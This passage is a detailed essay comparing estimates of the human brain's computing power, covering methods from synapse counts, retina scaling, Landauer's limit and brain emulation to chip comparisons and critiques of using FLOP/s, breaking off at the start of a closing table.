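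Carlsmith estimated how much computation the large network needs. Its first layer has 1,278 inputs, 35 time steps and 128 channels, so it needs about 5.7 million multiply-and-add operations for each millisecond of the cell's activity. The other six layers need about 3.4 million. Rounding the total up to ten million operations per millisecond, with two FLOPs in each, gives 2×10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron and 2×10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. The second figure is 20,000 times the top of his own range.

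He calls the result suggestive but doesn't treat it as strong evidence. Beniaguev's team said that a smaller network might do the same job, so their figure is an upper bound on how complex the cell's behaviour is. The network also predicted the behaviour of a simulated cell, not a living one, and in more detail than the brain's tasks may require. Multiplying by 10^11 also treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell, although most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with only a handful of inputs.

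Predicting a system's behaviour can also take more computation than the system itself could be used to perform. Forecasters use supercomputers to predict hurricanes, for example, but a hurricane couldn't be used to do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev's team proposed testing whether neurons are similar by training a real pyramidal cell to do something that a network of this size can do, such as telling handwritten digits apart. Success would be very strong evidence that the simple models leave out most of what a neuron does. Paul Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do this.

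### Learning, and what the count leaves out

Estimates of the brain's computation have to include learning, in which experience changes synapses and cells. Nobody knows what rule the brain follows when it learns. In the oldest family of models, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the two cells it joins, and each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs. The method that trains most AI systems roughly doubles the compute needed to run a network once. A model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't wipe out old ones. This might multiply the compute needed by 2 to 30. Some more elaborate training methods would need vastly more, but Carlsmith found nobody who thought the brain used them.

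Many of the physical changes are also slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of the tiny protrusions on dendrites where synapses form appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOPs for learning each time a spike crosses a synapse, the same as for transmitting the signal. His allowances for transmission, firing and learning add up to 3×10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s, but he works to the nearest order of magnitude and keeps the range at 10^13 to 10^17. He considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in the method. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain may adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses, which would raise the estimate because the brain has far more ion channels than synapses.

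The range includes nothing extra for several other ways in which brain cells affect one another. Carlsmith argues that even if these are important, they would add little to the total, because they are slower than spikes, less precisely aimed, less common, or less clearly involved in the brain's tasks. For example, neurons release large signalling molecules called neuropeptides, but releasing one packet takes several hundred spikes, and the molecules drift to whole populations of cells. Glia, the brain's other main class of cell, are about as numerous as neurons. Counting each one at the same rate as a neuron would roughly double the total at most, and one study found that each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. The electric fields around active neurons shift their neighbours' voltage by less than half a millivolt, whereas a resting neuron needs a shift of about 15 millivolts to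 fire.

Carlsmith's case for leaving processes out of his estimate is weakest for electrical synapses, where current flows directly from one cell into another. They are much rarer than chemical synapses, but they pass signals continuously, so a program might have to update them every millisecond. If a chemical synapse receives one spike per second, electrical synapses would have to be about a thousand times rarer to need less computation in total. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because the experts he consulted consider their role minor.

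### Scaling up from the retina

Hans Moravec avoided all these questions by looking at what a piece of the brain achieves. In Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, he chose the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its job is fairly well understood and robot vision programs do something similar. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports whether the light in one small patch of the image differs across space or over time. Moravec treated this as a million detections of edges or motion, repeated about ten times a second. His experience was that a program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so:

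- 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second for the retina
- 10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second for the brain

The factor of 100,000 is his figure for how many times larger the brain is than the retina by volume. The result is 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second, the unit used at the time). An instruction isn't the same as a FLOP, because it may only move a number or compare two, but most writers ignore the difference in estimates this rough.

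Moravec (1998) checked his estimate for the brain against chess in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to a problem as strange as chess, and took the near-equal match as support for the estimate.

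This is a weak check because nobody has measured how efficiently a brain plays chess. The one-thirtieth is the value that makes the two figures agree. If the retina calculation had given 10^16, Kasparov's implied efficiency would have been about one in 3,000, which sounds just as plausible.

The factor of 100,000 matters more. By Moravec's own numbers, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, which is only a thousand times as many. Scaling by neurons instead of volume would have given 10^12. It is also unclear whether 100 instructions cover everything the retina does at each point. In mice, for instance, a network of retinal cells not only detects motion but also registers the front edge of a moving object in nearly the same place regardless of its speed.

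Estimates based on neural networks that predict the retina's output are much higher. Researchers have trained such networks on recordings from salamander and primate retinas, and the less computationally demanding ones need about 10^7 FLOP/s for each cell whose fibre leaves the eye. A million such cells would need 10^13 FLOP/s, which is 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Multiplying by 1,000, the ratio of neurons in the brain to neurons in the retina, gives 10^16 for the brain, and using a larger ratio of 100,000 gives 10^18. Carlsmith's range for this approach is 10^16 to 10^20, with the higher figures coming from more computationally demanding networks and larger ratios.

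He gives these results very little weight, and the accuracy of the models suggests one reason. The salamander network's predictions had a correlation of just over 0.7 with the real responses, compared with 0.8 between the retina's own responses to repeated showings. In a 2016 talk, the neuroscientist Markus Meister described a much simpler model that takes a weighted sum of the light and passes it through a curve. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.8, compared with 0.85 to 0.9 between repeated responses. The experiments differed, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they provide little evidence that the extra arithmetic is necessary.

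### Scaling up from what AI programs can do

An image classifier does part of the job of the visual cortex, the region that handles most of what people see. ResNet-152 needs about 10^10 FLOP per picture, or 10^11 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. The whole brain would then need 10^13 FLOP/s if recognising objects were a hundredth of its work, or 10^15 if it were a ten-thousandth. Nobody knows the right fraction, because nobody has a full list of what else the visual cortex does. Carlsmith takes estimates of this kind only as weak evidence that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s isn't much too low.

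Other writers have compared programs with the parts of the brain that do similar work. The engineer Eric Drexler did this for image recognition, speech recognition and translation, and concluded in 2019 that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's capacity. Ray Kurzweil used a University of Texas simulation of part of the cerebellum, which took about 10^8 calculations per second for 10,000 neurons, or 10,000 per neuron. At that rate, the brain's 10^11 neurons would need 10^15 calculations per second. He got 10^14 from a program that locates sounds.

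These results are close, but they all depend on the program doing everything the brain region does. If it does only the easy part, the estimate is too low. The estimates could also be too high, because the programs may not have been efficient.

### The energy limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. A machine that replaces the numbers 2 and 3 with their sum has lost information, because 1 and 4 would have given the same sum. For each bit it loses, the machine must give off at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^-23) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, this is 3×10^-21 joules. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7×10^21 bits per second.

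Anders Sandberg published a limit of 1.6×10^22 in 2016. He used 1.3×10^-21 joules per bit, less than half the value the formula gives at body temperature.

Either figure is a limit on bit erasures, and converting it to FLOP/s takes further assumptions, including how many bits a FLOP erases. The ceiling is 7×10^21 FLOP/s if each FLOP erases one bit, and about 5×10^19 if it erases 128, the size of two 64-bit numbers. In principle, a computer can avoid erasing anything by keeping enough information to run every step backwards, in which case Landauer's principle sets no limit on its operations.

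The harder assumption is that replacing a process in the brain never takes more FLOPs than the number of bits the process erases. This isn't true of physical processes in general. Gas in a sealed, insulated flask gives off no heat, yet a program that followed every collision between its molecules would need an enormous amount of arithmetic. If the brain relied on something similar, imitating it could take a great deal of computation even though the brain stayed within its energy limit. For this reason, Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive. He still thinks the brain's tasks are unlikely to need more FLOP/s than the limit, partly because several of the experts he spoke to were confident of this and partly because the other methods give much lower numbers.

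### Traffic between neurons

Large computers use much of their time and energy to move data, and the brain also uses a lot of energy to send signals. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore compares how fast the two communicate internally, rather than how fast they do arithmetic. It uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), the score in a supercomputer test called Graph 500, in which a machine explores a huge random network by following the links from point to point. In the brain, the links are synapses, and a spike through a synapse counts as following one link. Multiplying 1.8×10^14 to 3.2×10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second gives the brain a score of 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS. The best computer in 2014 scored 2.3×10^13, near the bottom of that range.

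Each point in the Graph 500 test's network has about 32 links, while a neuron has thousands. The brain's links are probably more local, which would make them easier to follow. AI Impacts expects such differences to have only a small effect. It also assumes that a spike carries about as much information as a link in the test.

To get a figure in FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight supercomputers and found that they scored about 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. If brains had the same ratio, they would perform between 9×10^15 and 3.4×10^17 FLOP/s. This counts each spike through a synapse as about 530 FLOPs. That number reflects how engineers balanced arithmetic and communication in the eight machines, and isn't based on any data about brains. If the engineers had fitted twice as many arithmetic units to the same networks, the estimate for the brain would have doubled. AI Impacts acknowledges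 that it hasn't investigated whether the ratio applies to brains.

AI Impacts presents TEPS as a relatively independent check on other estimates. Comparing communication is useful in itself, but converting TEPS to FLOP/s isn't much of a check on Carlsmith's range. Both estimates start from the number of synapses and the average firing rate, so an error in either input would affect both results.

### Neurons at full speed

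Ma and Guo (August 2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, put the brain at 8.6×10^16 to 1.72×10^18 FLOP/s, which looks much higher than Carlsmith's estimate. They multiplied 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOPs per spike, roughly one FLOP for each of the neuron's synapses, and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second. That rate is the fastest a neuron could fire, because it needs half a millisecond to a millisecond to recover from each spike.

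Ma and Guo's estimate describes a theoretical peak that no brain could sustain, since Lennie calculated that even an average of two spikes per second would use too much energy. With Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, Ma and Guo's formula gives 8.6×10^12 to 8.6×10^14 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gets almost the same range by counting one FLOP each time a spike passes through a synapse, so the two estimates differ mainly because he uses an average firing rate instead of a peak.

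Ma and Guo derive a second figure, 6.24×10^18 FLOP/s, from the amount of information the brain could store. They calculate that amount by assuming that neurons can distinguish moments a Planck time apart, about 5×10^-44 seconds. They say the real limit is unknown and may lie between 10^-18 and 10^-12 seconds, but nothing in the behaviour of neurons, whose spikes last about a millisecond, suggests that they use timing even that fine.

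They defend this figure using Landauer's principle. At 128 bits per operation, computing at this rate would take at least 2.37 watts, which is 79% of the 3 watts they allow for the brain's computing and communication. They take the closeness as a sign that evolution has brought the brain near the physical limit and that their estimate is reasonable. But every lower estimate also fits within 3 watts. In 1998, the biologist Simon Laughlin and colleagues concluded that synapses and cells use between 10^5 and 10^8 times the physical minimum energy.

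### Copying a brain

The highest estimates come from people who want to copy a brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which must produce them through the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either remember the event or report that it didn't.

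In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. Modelling populations of neurons takes 10^15 FLOP/s, modelling a network of individual spiking neurons takes 10^18, and modelling the cells' electrical behaviour takes 10^22. Including the cells' chemistry raises the figure to 10^25, and following the states of their protein complexes raises it to 10^27. Following the random behaviour of single molecules takes 10^43. Participants at a workshop on emulation mostly thought that the necessary level lay somewhere between spiking neurons and cell chemistry, but they were not a random sample of neuroscientists.

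These numbers are rough even for this field. Carlsmith noticed that the figure for spiking neurons doesn't fit the method used for the rest of the list. With 10^15 synapses, 10 FLOPs per synapse at each time step, and 1,000 time steps per second, it should be 10^19 FLOPs per second.

Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still consider it unresolved which biological details an emulation needs, and they think only experiments can settle it. They want researchers to start with small animals such as the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Biologists have had a map of its connections since 1986, and models based on the map now reproduce some of the worm's behaviour. Simulating such a small nervous system takes very little computing, so these models are limited by missing data about how the cells work. For mammalian brains, Zanichelli and colleagues say the main hardware obstacles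 are now memory and the speed of connections between chips, rather than processing power. Teams have already used large clusters of AI chips to simulate networks of much simplified neurons approaching the scale of a human brain. Even an accurate FLOP/s figure for emulation would therefore leave out memory and connection speed, the constraints most likely to matter.

### Disagreements about facts and about the question

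| How the estimator got the figure | Amount per second | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes through synapses, firing and learning | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP | Computing that is plausibly enough for the brain's tasks |
| A deep network for every neuron | 2×10^21 FLOP | Predicting each neuron's voltage and spikes to the millisecond |
| The retina, from robot vision programs | 10^14 instructions | Doing the brain's work with efficient programs |
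| The retina, from neural networks | 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP | Predicting the retina's spikes, scaled up to the brain |
| An image classifier, if it does between 1/100 and 1/10,000 of the brain's work | 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP | Doing the brain's work with programs like today's |
| Landauer's principle at 20 watts | 7×10^21 bit erasures | A physical ceiling on erasures |
| Traffic between neurons | 9×10^15 to 3.4×10^17 FLOP | A supercomputer with as much internal traffic as a brain |
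| Every neuron firing as fast as it can | 8.6×10^16 to 1.72×10^18 FLOP | A peak that no brain could sustain |
| Storage capacity, with timing to the Planck time | 6.24×10^18 FLOP | A theoretical maximum |
| Emulation, from populations of neurons to single molecules | 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP | Copying the brain's workings at a chosen level of detail |

Much of the spread in the table comes from people answering different questions. The neuroscientist Henry Markram has given both 10^18 FLOP/s and 4×10^29 FLOP/s for simulating a human brain, the smaller figure for a very detailed simulation of its cells and the larger for a simulation of its molecules. Similarly, a physical ceiling of 7×10^21 is compatible with an estimate of 10^14, because a ceiling only limits how high the true figure could be. No experiment on brains could settle differences like these, which disappear once each author says what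 the figure is for.

Some disagreements are about facts. The number of synapses and the average firing rate are each uncertain by about a factor of ten, so knowing both exactly would narrow Carlsmith's range from four orders of magnitude to two. How much of the activity inside a neuron affects what a person can do is also a factual question, and the answer affects the estimate far more. Treating each neuron as a simple threshold gives 10^13 FLOP/s, while modeling it with a seven-layer network gives 10^21. Experiments like the one Beniaguev's team proposed could shrink that gap, and so could a better understanding of whether the brain uses the exact timing of spikes or only their average rate. Carlsmith guesses that the rate is enough in many cases but not in all. If so, much of the seven-layer network's arithmetic computes details that don't affect the brain's tasks.

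Agreement between estimates also needs scrutiny. The nine early calculations that Carlsmith lists share one method, so if that method is wrong, they are all wrong. Moravec's retina figure is better support for Carlsmith's range because it uses neither a synapse count nor a firing rate. But the range spans a factor of 10,000, so Moravec's figure would still fall inside it if it were ten times higher or lower.

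## Where floating-point counts misdescribe thinking

Some critics think FLOP/s is the wrong thing to estimate, so better estimates of the brain's FLOP/s would not satisfy them. They make several arguments, which people often conflate. The brain does no floating-point arithmetic. A count of operations leaves out what the operations achieve. A thinking machine needs more than arithmetic speed. And brains and chips work so differently that a chip's advertised speed may be a poor guide to how well it could run a brain-like program. Each argument needs its own reply because they challenge different claims.

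### A unit the brain does not use

Nothing known in a neuron stores numbers in floating-point form. A reader made this objection in a comment on AI Impacts' collection of brain estimates, and asked whether the figures were for single or double precision (32 or 64 bits). The reader accepted that FLOPS might matter for emulating a brain, but said this doesn't mean a brain works in floating-point values.

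Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, has described a simple model of a dendrite that shows how poorly floating-point operations can describe what a neuron does. In the model, ten neighbouring synapses must all receive spikes together to set off a small spike in their branch, and one branch spike is enough to affect the whole cell. The natural operations are therefore logical, with AND within each cluster of ten and OR between clusters. An artificial neuron that adds up its inputs would get some cases wrong, because ten spikes in one cluster and ten spikes scattered over ten clusters give the same total, but only the ten in one cluster have any effect. Byrnes doubts that real dendrites are this tidy, and neuroscientists disagree about which of their complexities matter.

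The same multiplication can take very different amounts of hardware. Carlsmith cites Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate that a digital circuit needs about 3,000 transistors to multiply two 8-bit numbers, while an analog circuit, which represents the numbers as electric currents, needs four to eight. A count of multiplications would be the same for both circuits.

Carlsmith replies that his estimates assume only that some number of FLOPs can do the same tasks as the brain. They don't require the brain to do anything like a FLOP or to resemble a computer in other ways, so it doesn't matter for his purpose that the brain has no standard clock, or that it is analog, noisy and attached to a body. Similarly, a wood stove uses no electricity, but its owner can still ask how many kilowatts of electric heating would keep the house as warm.

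*Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building a trained neural network into a block of glass, with its weights written as tiny variations in how the glass bends light. Light passing through the block would do most of the network's computation without any floating-point operations. But the designers could count the FLOPs the same network takes on an ordinary chip, so they would know how many are enough to replace the glass.

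Nobody has a program like that to count for the brain, so although the reply shows that it makes sense to ask how many FLOPs are enough, it doesn't support any particular answer. It also doesn't justify writing that the brain "performs a quadrillion calculations a second", which presents an analyst's conversion as a fact about brains.

### Equal arithmetic, unequal results

EfficientNet-B2 is a program that classifies images. According to Carlsmith, it needs about 10^9 FLOP per image, and its five best guesses from 1,000 possible labels include the right one about 95% of the time. If someone replaced its trained weights with random numbers, it would still do the same number of multiplications and additions, so at ten images a second both versions would run at 10^10 FLOP/s. But the random version's five best guesses should include the right label only about 0.5% of the time, the same as blind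 guessing.

Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that engineers normally start training a network from random weights, so most networks start in this useless random state. They also note that transformers, the design behind most large language models, do the same dense multiplications at every step whatever the input. A transformer therefore does as much arithmetic on gibberish as on a mathematical proof of the same length.

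Counting spikes through synapses has the same weakness. During an epileptic seizure, large groups of neurons fire much more than usual. By this count, the brain would be doing more computing, even though the person may be unconscious.

Carlsmith can answer that his figures assume the right software, which the random network lacks. He also observes that training turns computation, data and other resources into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. A count of operations that includes training compute therefore reflects part of the difference between the two versions of EfficientNet-B2.

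This is a good answer for someone who only wants to know whether the hardware is big enough, but not for someone who treats a rise in FLOP/s as a rise in intelligence, because a random network can run as fast as a trained one without having its abilities. Including training compute doesn't fully solve the problem. Training EfficientNet-B2 on a million pictures would take the same number of operations whether the labels were right or wrong. The computation needed for a given result also falls as methods improve, so even with correct labels, a given number of operations doesn't correspond to a fixed level of ability.

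### A chip and a brain compared on five resources

Carlsmith calls his focus on FLOP/s a key limitation, because it leaves out memory and bandwidth.

A chip's speed in FLOP/s reveals little about its memory bandwidth or the bandwidth between chips. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* reported that in September 2026 Nvidia lowered the Rubin chip's listed memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second and the bandwidth between chips from 3.6 to 3. The advertised speed stayed at 5×10^16 FLOP/s, so anyone who compared chips by that number would have noticed no change.

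In 2020, Carlsmith compared Nvidia's V100 with the brain on five resources. The table below repeats his comparison and adds a Rubin chip. Rubin's speed comes from Nvidia, and Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* gives the bandwidth between chips for both generations. Rubin's power consumption comes from AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin*, a weaker source that still lists the old memory bandwidth.

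| Resource | V100 (2017) | Rubin (2026) | Human brain | Rubin as a multiple of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-distance communication, bytes/s | 10^12 | 1.9×10^13 | 10^11 | 190 |
| Long-distance communication, bytes/s | 3×10^11 | 3×10^12 | 10^9 | 3,000 |
| Arithmetic at 16 bits, FLOP/s | 10^14 | 4×10^15 | 10^13 to 10^17 | 0.04 to 400 |
| Memory, bytes | 3×10^10 | 2.9×10^11 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 0.0003 to 0.003 |
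| Power used, watts | 300 | 1,800 to 2,300 | 20 | 90 to 115 |

Paul Christiano roughly estimated the brain's communication figures, assuming about ten bits per spike, and Carlsmith marked them as "not vetted". The memory figure assumes one byte per synapse. Carlsmith left the brain's arithmetic as a question mark, so the table uses the range he finds plausible based on counting spikes and modelling neurons.

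On these figures, the Rubin chip is far ahead of the brain in communication and far behind in memory. It uses about a hundred times as much power. In arithmetic, it could be well ahead or well behind. No single score can sensibly combine the rows, because their importance depends on the task.

The figures for short-distance communication may also measure different things in chips and brains. A chip uses its memory bandwidth largely to bring weights to the arithmetic units, whereas a brain leaves its weights in place and sends spikes to them. Christiano counts the spikes. Counting the synaptic weights the brain uses each second instead, at one byte per weight, gives 10^13 to 10^15 bytes per second. By that count, the Rubin chip's rate is between a fiftieth of the brain's and twice the brain's, rather than 190 times as high.

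Carlsmith discusses using a table like this to estimate the brain's missing figure, its FLOP/s. If the brain and a V100 are comparable on one measure, it is reasonable to guess that they are comparable on another. The V100 communicates 10 to 300 times faster than the brain on Christiano's figures, so perhaps the brain computes no faster than a V100, at 10^14 FLOP/s or less. But matching the brain's memory would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which suggests a figure of 3×10^17 FLOP/s or more.

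The same reasoning with a Rubin chip gives at most 4×10^15 FLOP/s from communication and at least 10^18 FLOP/s from memory. Both results have gone up, although only the chip has changed. Carlsmith gives this method little weight, and lists among its problems that the balance between communication and computation in computers changes over time.

The best defence of FLOP/s is that it measures one requirement on its own, so people can check the others separately. A machine has to do the arithmetic in time however much memory it has, and buyers can make up for a shortage of memory by adding chips.

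Requirements for computation and memory aren't fully separate, because a program can often use more of one to save the other. For example, it can multiply two 8-bit numbers without any arithmetic by looking up the answer in a table of 65,536 entries. For two 16-bit numbers, the table needs about 4.3 billion entries. Carlsmith rules out giant lookup tables by assuming that memory is adequate but not unrealistically abundant, and he acknowledges that less extreme trade-offs might also cause complications. An estimate of how many FLOP/s are enough is therefore incomplete unless it also states how much memory is available.

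### Sparse signals and dense arithmetic

Most neurons are silent at any given moment. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) estimates that an average neuron has 6,000 synapses and receives about 4,200 signals a second, but fires only once every 1.4 seconds. AI chips reach their top speeds on dense matrix arithmetic, which multiplies large grids of numbers, including the zeros.

Suppose 1,000 neurons each send signals to 1,000 others, and only one of the senders fires in a given millisecond. Counting spikes through synapses gives 1,000 events. A chip that represents the connections as a full grid performs a million multiplications, 999,000 of them by zero. Ordinary AI programs waste work this way too. Carlsmith quotes an estimate by Cerebras, a company that sells AI chips, that 50% to 98% of multiplications are wasted on hardware that can't skip zeros. Nvidia's Rubin chip can skip some,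 but this raises its top 4-bit speed by less than half.

Synapses also save energy by storing the weights they use, which a conventional chip has to fetch from memory. The brain still has to move its spikes, although Zador and colleagues say that storing weights in synapses eliminates the energy needed to move data. By one estimate that Carlsmith cites, spikes use 16% of the cortex's energy and processes at synapses use 44%.

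These differences matter only if the machine runs a brain-like program. Language models use dense arithmetic by design, so a chip's dense speed is a reasonable guide to how fast it can run them, provided the chip has enough requests to process together. Some chips suit sparse signals better, such as Intel's Loihi 2, which computes only when a spike arrives. An analyst who knows that a chip will waste most of its multiplications can increase the estimate to allow for this, but it is difficult to decide by how much.

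### Whether one gaming card could run general AI

In 2023, Byrnes argued that a single gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, is probably enough to run general AI. He meant a system that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and he considered only what it would take to run one a few years after people learn how to make it. The card performs 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s, has 24 gigabytes of memory and reads about 10^12 bytes per second.

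Byrnes assumed that 10^13 to 10^14 spikes pass through the brain's synapses each second and counted one FLOP for each, which gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s. He expected the real requirement to be much lower, because engineers who understood what a brain circuit achieves could program that function directly instead of imitating its cells. He suggested it might be lower by a factor of 100 but didn't justify that number.

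He later illustrated this with the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster. Less faithful imitations had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

Byrnes estimated the brain's memory from what a person knows instead of counting synapses. He guessed that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could be compressed to 100 gigabytes, and that it contains about 100 times as much as any person knows about things like vocabulary, celebrities and insects. A person's knowledge of these things would then take up one gigabyte. If it occupies a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex stores about ten gigabytes, or roughly a thousandth of a bit per synapse. The card could hold all ten gigabytes and read them 100 times a second.

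Critics objected that a FLOP in Byrnes's estimate isn't the same as a FLOP in the card's specifications. One pointed out that the card reaches its top speed only on dense matrices. Representing the brain's connections that way means filling the gaps with zeros, so 10^14 synapses become at least 10^15 matrix entries. Updating these 100 times a second takes 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's upper figure.

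If the program instead fetches one byte from memory for every spike, it needs 10^14 bytes per second, the combined bandwidth of 100 cards. Those cards would have only 2.4 terabytes of memory, about a fortieth of what is needed to store one byte per synapse.

A computer engineer who works on AI chips reached a similar conclusion from different inputs, assuming 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, updated 1,000 times a second. About 17 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do the arithmetic, but storing the connections would take 68 terabytes, which the engineer thought would require about 960 data-centre chips.

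David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, disagreed with Byrnes mainly about learning. He estimated 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, assuming that about ten quantities in each small part of a neuron affect one another and change 100 times a second. That also comes to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. He said his estimate would be much lower for a system that didn't have to learn or form memories.

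Byrnes replied to the engineer that a program need not store a number for every synapse. He noted that existing programs could recognise speech, label images and control robots with 100 to 100,000 times less memory than 68 terabytes. He also thought that a group of 100 neurons might do a single job that a chip could do more directly.

Another of his critics answered that a compact program is not necessarily fast. The brain may use many synapses because this reduces the work each thought requires. A comment on *Brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know* describes a similar trade-off in computers, where keeping data close to each processor reduces the energy needed to fetch it but takes more memory.

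The critics are right that nobody should compare Byrnes's 10^14 with the card's advertised speed if the program copies the brain's connections, but they haven't shown that it must copy them. Byrnes's memory estimate is weaker than his case about arithmetic, because it assumes that what language models store is a good guide to how much else a brain stores. He later wrote that changing the figure from 10 to 100 gigabytes wouldn't much affect his view. But 100 gigabytes wouldn't fit in the card's memory, and fetching the rest from elsewhere in the computer would be much slower.

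### Operations and words per joule

A comparison of energy efficiency divides the work done by the energy used. Olin-Ammentorp calculates the brain's efficiency by multiplying its synapses by their average firing rate and dividing by its power:

- 10^14 synapses × 0.7 spikes per second ÷ 20 watts = 3.5×10^12 operations per second per watt
- 10^15 synapses × 0.7 spikes per second ÷ 20 watts = 3.5×10^13 operations per second per watt

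In a survey of 170 AI chips, most were less efficient than even the lower figure. Some chips using 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approached or exceeded it, and Olin-Ammentorp thinks the gap may close within a decade.

A Rubin chip drawing 2,300 watts does about 1.5×10^13 operations per second per watt at 4 bits, which is within the brain's range, but only 1.7×10^12 at 16 bits, which is below it. The result again depends on the number format, and nobody knows which format corresponds to a synapse.

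Olin-Ammentorp also compares the energy used per word. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. Twelve language models running on Nvidia's data-centre chips typically used less. This comparison at least counts words produced rather than operations, but it ignores their quality. A model with random weights would use the same energy to produce nonsense. The brain also sees, hears and runs the body while a person talks, and Olin-Ammentorp counts the energy for all of that as energy used to produce words.

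He doesn't conclude that AI has caught up. He calls it "undoubtedly reductive" to equate a synapse's varied and partly random release of chemicals with a multiplication. He also explains that language models are efficient only when the chip processes many requests together, in what engineers call a batch. If *b* is the number of requests, the energy for each word or part of a word is roughly:

E(*b*) = (*mb* + *k*) / *b* = *m* + *k*/*b*

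Here *k* is the energy needed to load the model's weights, which all the requests in a batch share, and *m* is the extra energy for each request. Suppose *k* is 100 joules and *m* is 1 joule. A single request then uses 101 joules, but in a batch of 100, each request uses only 2. Larger batches make users wait longer, and a robot that has to react to its surroundings may have no other requests to batch with its own, whereas a brain is efficient with a batch of one.

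His other caveats concern memory and learning. At 4.7 bits per synapse, the brain could store 59 to 590 terabytes, while the largest system in the survey held 288 gigabytes. The brain figure is a potential capacity, and nobody has shown that synapses actually hold that much, so it can be thousands of times higher than Byrnes's ten gigabytes.

Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a person uses about as much energy in 25 years as it takes to train a fairly small language model with ten billion weights. He counts the whole body's 100 watts, which gives 22 megawatt-hours. Zador and colleagues estimate that training a leading model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours, roughly 2,300 times as much. But a company can copy a trained model at little cost, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning.

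Byrnes thinks energy efficiency matters little for whether general AI is possible. A machine that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts and cost about $2 an hour in electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, less than the minimum wage where he lives. That is a fair reply to the claim that the brain's low power proves machines can't match it. It applies less well to a battery-powered robot, or to a company trying to run millions of such machines.

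### Parameters against synapses

People also compare the size of an AI model with that of a brain by counting the model's parameters and the brain's synapses. A parameter is a number that training adjusts. Wright and colleagues say the largest current models have about 10^12 parameters, while a human brain has roughly 10^14 synapses. Because real neurons behave in more complex ways than artificial ones, Wright and colleagues think it reasonable to hypothesise that human-level intelligence may need 10^15 parameters, or even 10^18 or 10^21.

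They say they don't know whether future AI will need such large models. The argument is one of several reasons they give for developing hardware that could run such models, such as their block of glass. For 10^14 synapses, 10^15 parameters would be ten per synapse, and 10^21 would be ten million per synapse. They offer no calculation that favours one of these numbers over another.

Comparing parameter counts has much the same faults as comparing FLOP/s. Replacing every trained weight with a random number leaves the count unchanged. The count also doesn't measure speed, because a program can use each parameter many times or hardly at all.

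Comparing a program's parameters with the brain's synapses can be misleading. Many image-processing programs look for edges by sliding a grid of nine weights across the picture. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the grid visits 50,176 positions and does 451,584 multiplications, but the program stores only nine parameters. The brain's visual cortex can't slide one set of synapses across the scene, so it needs separate synapses for each part. If it did the same calculation at every position, it would use 451,584 synapses. An analyst who compared the two totals would think the program was about 50,000 times too small.

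Reuse on this scale shows that one parameter per synapse isn't a natural starting point, but it is specific to certain kinds of network, so it doesn't show that 10^12 parameters are enough for human-level intelligence. The best defence of the comparison is that parameters limit how much a model can store, which FLOP/s doesn't measure. If people know more than 10^12 parameters can hold, a model of that size would have to look some of it up elsewhere. Whether they do is far from settled, because Byrnes's and Olin-Ammentorp's estimates of how much the brain stores differ by a factor of at least 5,900.

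### Which claims the objections damage

| Objection | The machine does as much computing as a brain | The machine is fast enough for the brain's tasks | General AI is near |
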